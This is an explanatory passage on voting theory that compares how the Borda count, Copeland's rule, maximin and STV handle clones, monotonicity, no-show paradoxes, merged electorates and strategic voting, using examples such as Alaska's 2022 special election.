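Enough clones can therefore make up any deficit, as long as at least one voter prefers x to y. In the nine-voter election, E has the lowest Borda score and is 5 points behind B. Two voters prefer E to B, so each clone reduces the gap by 2. With three clones ranked below it, E wins with 42 points to B's 41. Elkind and colleagues prove that a party can do this for any losing candidate unless every voter prefers the same rival to that candidate.

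Adding a clone works best when voters agree on which clone is better. In the five-voter election, A has 6 points however the voters order B and B′, who share the other 9. If B gets 7 of those points and B′ gets 2, B wins. If they split the points 6–3, B ties with A, and if they split them 5–4, A wins.

A party can avoid this risk by cloning another party's candidate. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three ACBD ballots and one DCBA, on which A beats C by 9 points to 8. All four voters rank C directly above B. Replacing B with three clones gives C 16 points and A 15, whatever order the voters put the clones in. Under the Borda count, parties therefore have a reason to nominate extra candidates and to encourage certain rivals to do the same.

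### Copeland's rule

Under Copeland's rule, a clone of x gives an extra win to every candidate who beats x and an extra loss to every candidate who loses to x. Suppose there are six voters, and two rank the candidates ABC, two BCA and two CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each has one point. Then B is replaced with two clones, B and B′, and one voter in each pair ranks B higher while the other ranks B′ higher. A now beats two candidates and C loses to two, so A wins alone.

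| Candidate | Beats | Ties with | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, B′ | – | **2** |
| B | C | B′ | 1½ |
| B′ | C | B | 1½ |
| C | A | – | 1 |

A now wins alone. If most voters preferred B to B′ instead, B would also have two points and would tie with A. C does worse either way, because it now loses to two candidates instead of one.

In the nine-voter election, two extra clones of B would give C and D four wins each, because both beat B. A loses to B, so it would stay on three wins and no longer win the election.

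But Copeland's rule limits cloning in a way that the Borda count does not. Elkind and colleagues show that with an odd number of voters and complete ballots, clones can turn a loser into a winner or joint winner only if the loser is in the uncovered set. On the nine ballots, E is the only candidate outside that set, so no number of clones can make E win or tie.

### Maximin

Maximin passes the test when clones come in pairs. If x gets a twin, every other candidate does as well against the twin as against x, so nobody else's score changes. At least one of the twins doesn't lose to the other and keeps x's old score, so the pair does as well as x did alone.

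With three clones, each can lose badly to another. This is how D won the earlier 15-voter election, in which A, B and C are clones. If A withdraws, B wins, beating C 10–5 and D 9–6. D's victory therefore depends on the number of clones running against it.

Maximin is still immune to spoilers by Holliday and Pacuit's definition, which doesn't count a losing candidate as a spoiler if it beats the candidate it harms, as A beats B here. Tideman's test does count this as a failure if the two candidates are clones.

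In principle, clones can change the result as much under maximin as under the Borda count. Elkind and colleagues replace a strong candidate with as many clones as there are voters. Each voter ranks the clones in the same circular order but starts from a different clone, so for every clone, all but one of the voters prefer the clone before it in the circle.

That takes extraordinary coordination. When five voters ranked 20 clones at random, only one of a million trials produced such defeats for every clone. With seven voters, none of a million did. Most uses of the trick would need less extreme defeats, but still a strong cycle among the clones. If all voters rank the clones in the same order, the top one keeps the original candidate's score and cloning has no effect, whereas the Borda count is most vulnerable to cloning in that case.

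### Why STV passes

We can compare an STV count in which several clones stand with one in which only one of them does, leaving ties aside for now.

1. Each ballot counts for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Because every voter ranks the clones together, the clones' piles contain exactly the ballots that a single member would hold. The other candidates' piles are the same in both counts.
2. When a clone drops out and another remains, all of its ballots pass to other clones. The group's total doesn't change.
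3. An outsider drops out only if its pile is smaller than every other pile, including each clone's. It is then also smaller than the group's combined pile, so the same outsider would drop out next if the group had only one member.
4. The last clone holds the group's whole total. It drops out only if that total is the smallest pile, in which case a single member would drop out too.

The outsiders therefore leave in the same order, and the group survives just as long. Splitting a candidate into clones neither helps nor hurts the group, although it may affect which member wins. In the school election, Charlotte would have dropped out and Michelle would have won.

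Drawing lots among tied candidates gives a group with two tied members two chances of being picked. Tideman instead suggests trying every way of breaking ties during the count, then choosing the possible winner ranked highest on one randomly selected voter's ballot.

The guarantee covers only exact clones. Begich and Palin belonged to the same party, but 19,119 Alaskans, about a tenth of those who voted for one of the three candidates, ranked Peltola between them. The proof doesn't apply once ballots can transfer to a candidate outside the group while one of its members is still in the race.

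| Rule | Independent of clones? | Effect of clones |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | A weaker clone adds points to the candidate above it |
| Copeland's rule | No | Each clone repeats the original's wins and losses |
| Maximin | For pairs, but not for three or more | Clones in a cycle can give one another heavy defeats |
| STV | Yes, with suitable tie-breaking | The group's ballots collect behind its last member |

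One could make any rule pass the clone test by first finding the clones and holding a separate contest among them. Tideman rejects this as incoherent. A single voter could change the winner by ranking an outsider between two clones, because they would then no longer count as clones.

Tideman's paper introduced ranked pairs, which always elects the Condorcet winner and is independent of clones except in some cases with ties. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) removed those exceptions with a special tie-breaker. So STV's success with clones is also not a decisive reason to prefer it to rules that elect the Condorcet winner.

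### Arrow's condition and Maskin's

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a much stronger condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, for rules that rank all the candidates. It requires the order of A and B to depend only on which of the two each voter prefers. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule can meet this condition, produce a ranking from every profile and respect every unanimous preference, unless a single voter dictates the result. All four rules therefore fail Arrow's independence condition.

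Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, considers Arrow's condition too strict, because a voter who ranks other candidates between A and B probably feels more strongly about the choice between them. Maskin's weaker version lets a rule also use the number of candidates each voter ranks between A and B. The Borda count meets this weaker condition because that number determines the difference in points a ballot gives A and B.

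The other three rules fail even the weaker condition. On the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, all four rules tie A and B. Suppose the first voter moves C to the top, changing ABC to CAB. Every voter still has A and B in the same order, with the same number of candidates between them. The Borda count gives A and B 2 points each, so they still tie. But Copeland's rule now ranks A above B, while maximin and STV rank B above A.

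Maskin proves that only the Borda count meets the weaker condition along with several others that most familiar rules satisfy. His proof treats the electorate as a continuous mass, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to a finite number of voters. They also require that small changes in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much.

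Maskin also argues that the weaker condition prevents spoilers, meaning candidates who split the vote by taking first places from somebody else. This is consistent with the Borda count's weakness against clones. B′ took no first places from anyone. It helped B by appearing between B and A on two ballots, and Maskin's condition allows a rule to take those positions into account.

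## Changing rankings, adding voters and merging electorates

With the same candidates, a voter may rank one of them higher, more people may vote, or two districts may pool their ballots. Of the four rules, only the Borda count responds sensibly in all three cases, but it is also the easiest to exploit by ranking candidates insincerely.

### Moving the winner up

Suppose x wins, and one voter then moves x up the ballot without reordering the other candidates. For each rival y that x passes, N(x,y) goes up by 1 and N(y,x) goes down by 1. Contests between two rivals don't change. So no number in x's row of the pairwise table falls, and no number in any other row rises.

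If x wins under Borda, Copeland or maximin, and some voters then move x up their ballots without reordering the other candidates, x still wins. Social choice theorists call this property monotonicity. All three rules score a candidate from its row in the table of pairwise votes. Borda adds up the row, Copeland counts the wins in it, and maximin takes its smallest number. Moving x up cannot lower any of these scores for x or raise them for a rival.

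STV is not monotonic, as the Alaska special election of August 2022 shows. Graham-Squire and McCune imagine that 6,000 voters who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second.

| | Actual ballots | After 6,000 voters switch |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola, first places | 75,799 | 81,799 |
| Palin, first places | 58,973 | 52,973 |
| Begich, first places | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| Drops out | Begich | Palin |
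| Last round | Peltola beats Palin 91,266–86,026 | Begich beats Peltola 87,859–85,451 |

If 6,000 of Palin's supporters switched to Peltola, Peltola would lose the election. Palin, whom Peltola could beat, would fall behind Begich and be eliminated, and Begich would then beat Peltola. The same would happen with any number of switches from 5,164 to 8,407. With fewer, Palin would stay ahead of Begich, and with more, Peltola would have enough votes to beat Begich too.

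A winner can lose in this way only in a close race. With three candidates and complete ballots, each must have more than a quarter of the first places, a condition that McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, credit to earlier work. The new winner needs more than half of the votes in the last round. These come from its own pile and the smaller pile of the candidate who has just dropped out, so its own pile must hold more than a quarter of the votes. That pile was the smallest of the three in the original count, so the other two also held more than a quarter.

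A losing candidate can also win by being ranked lower on some ballots. In the 2020 race for San Francisco's District 7, the last three candidates were Engardio with 14,119 votes, Melgar with 11,652 and Nguyen with 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated, and Melgar beat Engardio. Graham-Squire and McCune take 800 ballots that rank Engardio first, Nguyen second and Melgar third, and swap the first two names. Nguyen then has 11,655 votes, three more than Melgar, so Melgar is eliminated instead and Engardio beats Nguyen by 17,369 to 17,363.

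That result needs between 798 and 802 changed ballots. With fewer, Melgar doesn't drop out, and with more, Engardio no longer beats Nguyen. No campaign could plan something so precise, and Graham-Squire and McCune doubt that voters would ever try. Fox and Bruyns reply that nobody has to try, because support shifts during any campaign. Suppose the 6,000 Alaskans had favoured Peltola until the last week and then moved to Palin. Losing their support would have made Peltola the winner, but the ballots wouldn't show this because they record only final choices.

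### Staying home

Voters can also get a better result by not voting, a problem called the no-show paradox. In Alaska, 34,049 people ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last, and Peltola won. If 6,000 of them had stayed home, Palin would have had 52,973 first places and been eliminated. Begich, their second choice, would then have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451. Graham-Squire and McCune call this the first documented case of the paradox in an American ranked-choice election.

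The paradox cannot occur under the Borda count. A new ballot that ranks x above y gives x more points than y, so if x was winning, y cannot overtake it. The winner is then either still x or a candidate the new voter prefers to x. The same argument works for every positional scoring rule, including plurality, as long as ties are broken in a fixed order.

With three candidates, maximin is safe too. Suppose A is winning and one more person votes.

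- If the new ballot ranks A first, A still wins, because maximin satisfies positive involvement.
- If it is BAC, C's score doesn't change, because C gains no support against anyone. A's score cannot fall, so C cannot overtake A. Only B can, and the new voter prefers B.
- If it ranks A last, any change of winner is an improvement for the new voter.

The argument for the middle case fails with four candidates, because a voter's third choice gains support against the fourth. Suppose seven voters cast two ABCD ballots, two CDAB ballots, and one each of BCDA, BCAD and DABC. Two more voters then join and both cast DACB.

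| Maximin score | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven voters | **3** | 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Nine voters | 3 | 2 | **4** | 3 | C |

The newcomers prefer A to C, but A would have won without them. Their ballots help C in its worst contest, which is against their last choice, B, but don't help A in its worst contest, which is against their first choice, D.

Other rules share this defect. Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates, no rule can avoid the paradox if it always elects the Condorcet winner and always picks a single winner. The proof used 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) reduced the number to 12 using a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver also found a rule for four candidates that always elects the Condorcet winner and avoids the paradox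 with up to 11 voters. So 12 is the smallest number of voters that makes the paradox unavoidable with four candidates. A smaller committee could avoid it, but not by using maximin, as the example with nine voters shows.

Under Copeland's rule, voters can get a worse result by voting even when there are only three candidates, because a cycle leaves all three tied and the tie-breaker may pick somebody other than the maximin winner. If it picks B or C in the earlier election with four ABC ballots, three BCA and two CAB, extra supporters of that candidate could make a rival they like less the Condorcet winner. The earlier theorem of Brandt and colleagues shows that every homogeneous three-candidate rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has this problem unless it chooses from the maximin winners.

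### Merging two electorates

If A wins in both the north and the south of a city, one would expect A to win the whole city. The Borda count guarantees this because it meets Young's consistency condition, but Copeland, maximin and the single transferable vote do not guarantee it.

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) gives an example for STV with two groups of 13 voters each. The first group casts six BAC ballots, four ABC and three CAB. The second casts six CAB, four ACB and three BAC.

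| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first places | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B, first places | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| C, first places | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| What happens | C drops out, A beats B 7–6 | B drops out, A beats C 7–6 | A drops out |

A survives each separate count because a different rival is weak in each group. Neither rival is weak in the merged group, so A drops out, even though A would beat either B or C by 17–9 head to head.

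If the candidates drop out in the same order in both groups, this cannot happen. In each round, the candidate with the fewest votes in both groups also has the fewest overall.

McCune and Wilson looked for real elections whose ballots could be divided in this way. In Alaska's Senate District E in 2022, Cathy Giessel had 5,653 first-place votes, Roger Holland 5,535 and Roselynn Cacy 5,521. Cacy was eliminated and Giessel won. But the ballots can be split into groups of 1,614 and 15,095 so that Holland wins the first by 737 to 735 and the second by 6,887 to 6,337. With a different split, Cacy wins both groups.

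As far as anyone knows, the voters in each of these groups have nothing in common. Holland would have a stronger complaint if he had won both geographic halves of the district. McCune and Wilson's estimates of how often such a split exists need the same caution, because they count every election with at least one such split, even though most ways of dividing its voters may cause no trouble. The estimates are 24.9 per cent of three-candidate elections if every possible tally of complete ballots is equally likely, and about 17 per cent if voters and candidates lie on a left–right line.

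Nine voters are enough to show how merging two groups can change the winner under rules that always elect the Condorcet winner. In a group of six, two voters rank the candidates ABC, two BCA and two CAB, so all three candidates tie under Copeland's rule and maximin. In a group of three, two voters rank them ACB and one CAB, so A wins. When all nine vote together, C wins by beating both A and B 5–4. Choosing a different winner in the first group would not avoid the problem, because one can change the second group's ballots so that the same candidate wins there too but loses when the groups merge.

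Brandt and colleagues found that the conflict already exists with eight voters. They also constructed a version of maximin that avoids it for up to seven voters, using an elaborate tie-breaker that favours some candidates over others. If a rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, five voters are enough for the conflict.

A supporter of Condorcet winners can answer that A's claim in the nine-voter example is weaker than it looks. A only ties for first in the group of six, where C beats A 4–2. That group's result doesn't reflect the defeat, but those votes still count when the groups merge.

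The answer is less persuasive when the same candidate wins both groups outright. Conitzer and Sandholm give a four-candidate example for maximin. In each group, A's worst defeat is by 6 votes, B's by 8, C's by 10 and D's by 12, so A wins both. When the groups merge, C's worst defeat is by 2 votes and A's is by 4, so C wins. C's 10-vote defeats were against different rivals, each of whom C beat in the other group. Conitzer and Sandholm also give a five-candidate example for Copeland's rule in which both groups produce the ranking A, B, C, D, E but the merged ballots put B first.

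### Which rules can be estimates of the truth

These examples matter to anyone who, like Condorcet, treats votes as judgements about which candidate is really best. A noise model gives the probability of each ballot given the truth. The maximum likelihood estimate is the answer under which the ballots cast are most probable. Conitzer and Sandholm ask which common rules have a noise model under which they always give this estimate, assuming that voters err independently and with the same probabilities.

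If A is the candidate most likely to be the best given one group's ballots, and also given a second group's, then it is also the most likely given both groups' ballots together, because the probabilities of independent ballots multiply. So a rule cannot be a maximum likelihood estimate of the best candidate if A can win in each group but lose when the groups are merged. This excludes STV, Copeland's rule and maximin.

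The Borda count passes. Suppose that each voter is twice as likely to put the best candidate first as second, twice as likely to put it second as third, and so on down the ballot, and that the order of the other candidates is random. Each Borda point then doubles the probability of a ballot:

probability of the ballots if x is best = a constant × 2^(Borda score of x)

In the original nine-voter election, B leads A and C by one point. If all five candidates were equally likely to be the best before the vote, B now has about a 46 per cent chance of being the best, and A and C have 23 per cent each. The same construction works for any scoring rule if the odds are changed, so it isn't specific to Borda. The estimate's reliability depends on whether voters make errors in this pattern.

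STV does better if the aim is to estimate the whole ranking. When two groups produce the same STV ranking, their candidates drop out in the same order, so the merged ballots give that ranking too. Conitzer and Sandholm find a noise model that makes STV's ranking the most likely one, but it is a strange model in which putting the truly worst candidate first is by far the rarest mistake. Copeland's rule and maximin fail for rankings as well, since the two groups in each example agree on the entire ranking. With three candidates, though, maximin elects the same candidate as Kemeny's rule, which finds the most likely ranking in Condorcet's own model. The maximin winner therefore comes first in that ranking.

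### Ranking insincerely

If three voters cast ABC and two cast BAC, A wins the Borda count with 8 points to B's 7. If the two BAC voters cast BCA instead, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7. Ranking a strong rival below a weaker candidate is called burying. It fails here under the other three rules because A has a majority of first places, so A beats everyone head to head and wins the STV count immediately.

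Burying can also work under maximin when no candidate has such a majority. In the next example, three voters prefer ABC, four prefer BAC and two prefer CAB. All four rules elect A if everyone votes sincerely.

| Ballots | Borda count | Copeland's rule | Maximin | STV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere: 3 ABC, 4 BAC, 2 CAB | A | A | A | A |
| B's supporters bury A: 3 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB | B | three-way tie | B | A |
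| A's supporters bury B in return: 3 ACB, 4 BCA, 2 CAB | C | C | C | A |

If B's supporters bury A, C beats A 6–3, which creates a cycle. A's worst defeat is now larger than B's, which is 5–4 against A. If A's supporters retaliate by burying B, C becomes the Condorcet winner and has the highest Borda score, although seven of the nine voters think C is the worst candidate. Neither tactic changes the STV result, because the ballots of A's and B's supporters stay with their first choices to the end.

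Durand (2026) works out when burying can succeed under maximin in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* Suppose A is the Condorcet winner, but some voters prefer B. They already rank B above A, so they cannot add to B's support against A. They can only rank A below some third candidate C, which reduces A's support against C to the number of voters who prefer A to both B and C. If that number is larger than N(B,A), the attempt fails. In the example, it is 3 and N(B,A) is 4.

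STV gives voters a different reason to be insincere. Graham-Squire and McCune show that in Alaska, 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second could have elected Begich by ranking him first. On the ballot totals above, 2,582 would have been enough. They would not have needed to do this under the other three rules, because Begich wins anyway. This strategy is called compromising, and it is familiar to voters from plurality elections.

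Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more candidates can win, any rule that always picks a single winner sometimes rewards voters for ranking candidates insincerely, unless one voter dictates the result. It is therefore more useful to compare how often each rule does this.

### How often insincerity could pay

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, built 126,637 three-candidate elections from surveys in which Germans rated politicians. They checked whether any group of voters could change their ballots and elect somebody they all preferred to the candidate who wins when everyone votes sincerely. This was impossible in 98.0 per cent of elections under STV, 84.6 per cent under maximin and 62.3 per cent under the Borda count. The figure for Copeland's rule depends on how it breaks ties between candidates.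 With three candidates and no tied head-to-head contests, it is 98.0 per cent with STV as the tie-breaker and 76.9 per cent with Borda scores.

Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that with three candidates, STV is open to manipulation in exactly the same elections as a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the STV winner otherwise. STV's resistance to manipulation therefore doesn't come from its sometimes passing over the Condorcet winner.

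Durand extends the comparison to more candidates. In his model, each voter adopts one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Each rule has a threshold value of θ. In a large electorate, some group of voters can almost always gain by voting insincerely if θ is below that threshold, but almost never if it is above.

For maximin the threshold follows from the burying condition. Let A be first in the favoured ranking. A random ballot puts A above two given rivals with probability 1/3, and puts B above A with probability 1/2. A is safe if

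θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2

which means that θ is greater than 1/7. For Copeland's rule, A must keep a majority against C even after the burying, so the right-hand side becomes 1/2 and the threshold rises to 1/4. For the Borda count with m candidates it is (m − 2)/(m + 1), which keeps growing as more candidates stand.

| Rule | Threshold with five candidates | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| STV | 0 | 0 |
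| Maximin | 14% | 14% |
| Copeland's rule | 25% | 25% |
| Borda count | 50% | 73% |

Durand's earlier paper, *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025), examines STV. Suppose that in every group of k candidates that includes A, more than 1/k of voters prefer A to all the others in the group. Then voters who prefer B to A cannot get A eliminated before B. While both remain, every ballot that sincerely counts for A comes from someone who prefers A to B and so has no reason to join them. Those ballots alone keep A above the average, and STV eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes, who can never be above the average. In the model, even a tiny θ makes it almost certain that a large electorate has a candidate like A.

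The model is crude, but Durand finds that the rules rank in nearly the same order on real preferences, taken from Netflix film ratings and ballots from 162 political elections. In the Netflix data, STV was open to manipulation in fewer than 12 per cent of cases for every number of candidates from 3 to 11.

All these figures measure opportunities for manipulation, on the assumption that the plotters know everyone else's ballots, act together and meet no resistance. C's victory in the example above shows what can happen when the other side responds, so we can infer little from the figures about how often voters would actually try.

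Working out a successful insincere ballot can be difficult when there are many candidates. *Eliminating the Weakest Link* (Davies, Narodytska and Walsh, 2012) lists STV and a variant of Copeland's rule among the rules that make this NP-hard for a single voter. It is easy under the Borda count, where the voter puts their favourite first and ranks the rest from weakest to strongest. Removing candidates in rounds often makes the calculation harder, and Nanson's rule, which removes them using Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate. But the paper notes that the rounds also make Nanson's rule non-monotonic, unlike the Borda count.

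## How often the four rules disagree

Constructed examples show that the four rules can disagree, but not how often they do. Evidence of how often comes from exact probabilities, simulations and real ballots. Exact probabilities describe elections in which voters choose their rankings at random. This gives a neutral basis for comparing the rules, but no real electorate votes that way. Simulations add features such as left–right politics and show which of them make the rules agree more often. Real ballots are the only direct evidence, but they come from the few places that publish them, and nearly always from voters who knew that STV would pick the winner.

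### Random ballots

Under impartial culture with three candidates, each voter independently chooses one of the six rankings with equal probability. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) compares this model with impartial anonymous culture, in which every possible tally of the number of voters with each ranking is equally likely.

With 1,000 voters and two candidates, impartial culture treats each vote as a coin toss, so the winner almost never gets more than 55 per cent. Under the anonymous variant, every result from 0–1,000 to 1,000–0 is equally likely, so landslides are common.

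For three candidates and many voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner under impartial culture depends on how closely A's result against B is linked to A's result against C. A voter who ranks A first or last treats both rivals the same way, and four of the six rankings do that. In the other two, A is in the middle and the two results go opposite ways. The correlation between A's two margins is therefore 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3. In a large electorate the margins follow a bell curve, for which a standard formula gives

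chance that A beats both rivals = 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 30.41%

B and C have the same chance as A of being the Condorcet winner, and only one candidate can be, so a Condorcet winner exists in 91.23 per cent of elections. The other 8.77 per cent have a cycle. With only three voters, 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. Under the anonymous variant with many voters, the chance of a cycle is exactly one in sixteen.

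### Half of all elections, or four-fifths

The best-known figure for agreement looks much worse, at 0.50116. This is the probability that a wide family of rules all pick the same winner in a large electorate with three candidates under impartial culture. Merlin, Tataru and Valognes calculated it, and Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski (2025) cite it in *Agreement among Voting Rules under Single-Peaked Preference Distributions*.

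That family includes every positional scoring rule, from plurality to the rule that elects whoever has the fewest last places. As the value of a second place rises from 0 to 1, each candidate's score changes linearly, so a candidate who leads at both 0 and 1 leads at every value in between. If that candidate is also the Condorcet winner, Copeland's rule, maximin and STV elect the same candidate. With three candidates, STV fails to elect a Condorcet winner only if that candidate has the fewest first places.

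William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn had earlier found that all the scoring rules agree in 53.46 per cent of elections. Merlin and colleagues calculated how often a Condorcet winner exists but the scoring rules all agree on a different candidate, as they do on Condorcet's 81 ballots. Subtracting that figure from 53.46 per cent gives how often the scoring rules agree without rejecting a Condorcet winner.

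| Three candidates, impartial culture | Share of elections |
|---|---|
| All scoring rules elect the Condorcet winner | 50.1% |
| All scoring rules elect the same candidate, who is not the Condorcet winner | 1.8% |
| All scoring rules elect the same candidate, and there is no Condorcet winner | 1.5% |
| The scoring rules disagree | 46.5% |

The four rules in the nine-voter election agree far more often than half the time. With three candidates, they all elect the same person exactly when there is a Condorcet winner whom both the Borda count and STV elect. (In a cycle, Copeland's rule ties all three.)

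Under the Borda count, a Condorcet winner A finishes behind B when three conditions on the margins hold, namely A's two victories and the earlier inequality. This happens in 1.50 per cent of elections. Any of the three candidates could be the Condorcet winner, and either rival could overtake them, so the Borda count passes over a Condorcet winner in 6 × 1.50, or 9.0 per cent of all elections. When a Condorcet winner exists, the Borda count elects them 90.1 per cent of the time. STV does so 96.3 per cent of the time, and passes over a Condorcet winner in 3.4 per cent of all elections. Both rules may miss the Condorcet winner in some of the same elections, so all four rules agree in between 79 and 82 per cent of elections. The lower figure of one half comes from requiring plurality and its mirror image to agree as well.

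The Borda count and maximin elect different candidates in 11.8 per cent of elections. In 9.0 per cent of elections, maximin elects the Condorcet winner and the Borda count does not. The remaining 2.8 per cent are cycles, and they make up about a third of all cycles.

STV can also elect the candidate who comes last under the Borda count. McCune and Wilson put the chance of this at 2.8 per cent under impartial culture and 1.8 per cent under the anonymous variant. In their example, six voters cast ABC, eight BCA, four CAB and one CBA. C drops out and A beats B 10–9, although A has only 16 Borda points to B's 23 and C's 18.

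### More candidates

As the number of candidates grows, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely to exist, and STV becomes much less likely to elect one. In 1984, Samuel Merrill simulated random elections with 25 voters. The table shows his figures for STV and the Borda count alongside the chance that a large electorate has no Condorcet winner.

| Candidates | No Condorcet winner | STV elects an existing one | Borda elects an existing one |
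|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 96% | 91% |
| 4 | 18% | 93% | 87% |
| 5 | 25% | 89% | 86% |
| 7 | 37% | 85% | 85% |
| 10 | 49% | 78% | 84% |

STV elects the Condorcet winner more often than the Borda count when there are few candidates, but less often when there are many. With ten candidates, each gets about a tenth of the first places, and a Condorcet winner has to survive eight eliminations to reach the last round. The Borda count uses every place on every ballot at once, so having few first places hurts a candidate less.

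### Voters on a left–right line

Political preferences are not random. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered from left to right so that every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. With three candidates, this means nobody ranks the centre one last. Single-peaked preferences never produce a majority cycle, and with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is always the Condorcet winner.

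Mousseau and colleagues study two ways of generating random single-peaked ballots. In Toby Walsh's model, every single-peaked ranking is equally likely. In Vincent Conitzer's model, every candidate is equally likely to be a voter's favourite, and the voter then ranks the rest by repeatedly choosing at random between the nearest remaining candidates on the left and right.

Both models favour the candidate in the middle of the row. Everyone whose favourite is in the middle or on the right prefers the middle candidate to any rival on the left, and in a symmetrical model that is more than half of the voters. In a large electorate, Copeland's rule and maximin therefore almost always elect the middle candidate. Mousseau and colleagues prove that under Walsh's model the Borda count does too, even with few voters. With three candidates and 100 voters, their formula gives a chance of at least 99.8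 per cent.

The rules agree more often here because the model makes one candidate so strong that most rules pick that candidate. Mousseau and colleagues warn that in an experiment on such ballots, two rules may look alike only because of the ballots used.

STV is an exception, as the first places show. In Conitzer's model with three candidates, each gets about a third of them, so chance decides who drops out first. About one time in three it is the centre candidate, the Condorcet winner. In Walsh's model with seven candidates, the expected first places, out of every 64, are

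1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1

The two outermost candidates on each side drop out, and their ballots move inwards. The three remaining candidates then have 22, 20 and 22, so the middle one drops out next. In a large electorate, STV therefore almost always rejects the Condorcet winner, whom the other three rules elect. With three or five candidates in the same model, the middle candidate survives and all four rules agree. A left–right electorate prevents cycles, but it can produce the centre squeeze that makes STV differ from the other rules.

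### Electorates built from survey data

*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* replaces these invented distributions with answers to the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. Respondents describe themselves on a seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative. For each state, the simulation places 100,001 voters on a line of length 1 to match those answers, then picks three or four of them at random as candidates. It repeats this 100,000 times for each version of the model.

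In the simplest version, everybody votes, knows where every candidate stands and ranks them all. In other versions, voters may leave distant candidates off the ballot, stay at home if no candidate is close enough, or misjudge where candidates stand. When ballots can be incomplete, the study has about a third of voters name only one candidate, as in real American elections.

More than 99 per cent of the simulated elections have a Condorcet winner, so Copeland's rule and maximin almost always agree. For STV and the Borda count, the study mainly reports how far the winner is from the median voter. These are the averages over all states for four candidates and electorates with two opposing camps:

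| Rule | Ideal voters | Some leave out distant candidates | Truncation, abstention and misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.101 | 0.144 | 0.173 |
| Borda count | 0.122 | 0.157 | 0.166 |
| STV | 0.142 | 0.148 | 0.183 |

With ideal voters, the STV winner is on average 41 per cent further from the median than the maximin winner. When voters leave out distant candidates, the gap shrinks to 3 per cent. A left-wing voter who ranks only left-wing candidates no longer helps the centre candidate against the right, so the centre candidate loses much of the support that would make them the Condorcet winner.

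But two rules can elect different candidates who are equally moderate. In one version of the simulation for Michigan, with four candidates and voters in three camps, STV and maximin chose different winners about 35 per cent of the time, although their winners were, on average, at similar distances from the median. STV more often picked candidates from the centre and moderate left, and maximin more often picked them from the moderate right. The 35 per cent rate is a poor guide to real elections in Michigan, where parties choose candidates and weak ones seldom have a chance of winning. In the simulation, any voter can become a candidate, so several serious contenders often have similar positions on the left-right line.

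### Real ballots

In public elections, a Condorcet winner almost always exists. Todd and Volić checked four collections of ballots:

| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 328 | 100% |
| CIVS online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 | 73.6% |

Copeland's rule and maximin agree in every election counted in the third column. Most of the Scottish ballots come from elections for several seats, in which a party may run more than one candidate, so they are a less direct guide to single-seat elections.

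The online polls are very different, with an average of about 27 voters and ten options, according to Ding and colleagues, who use almost the same CIVS collection. Exact ties are common with so few voters, so some of these polls have a tied contest at the top instead of a cycle. Even so, if ballots were random, about half of large elections with ten options would have no Condorcet winner, nearly twice the rate in the CIVS polls.

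Fox and Bruyns tested the Borda count on 421 American elections, 419 of which had a Condorcet winner. How often the Borda count failed to elect that candidate depended on how it handled truncated ballots. The last two columns below follow from their figures if STV failed to elect the Condorcet winner only in Alaska in August 2022 and Burlington in 2009. Every version of the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner in those two elections.

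| Points for unranked candidates | Borda misses the Condorcet winner | Borda and STV disagree | All four rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 13 of 419 (3.1%) | 17 of 421 (4.0%) | 404 of 421 (96%) |
| Untreated | 20 of 419 (4.8%) | 24 of 421 (5.7%) | 397 of 421 (94%) |
| Modified | 23 of 419 (5.5%) | 26 of 421 (6.2%) | 394 of 421 (94%) |

So the choice among the four rules would have made no difference in about 19 out of 20 elections. But in 228 of the 421, one candidate had a majority of first places, and Copeland's rule, maximin and STV must all elect such a candidate. Only one of those candidates lost under the averaged Borda count, a Republican in a 2022 race for Alaska's state legislature who had 52 per cent of the first places. The four rules agree in 177 of the other 193 elections, or 92 per cent.

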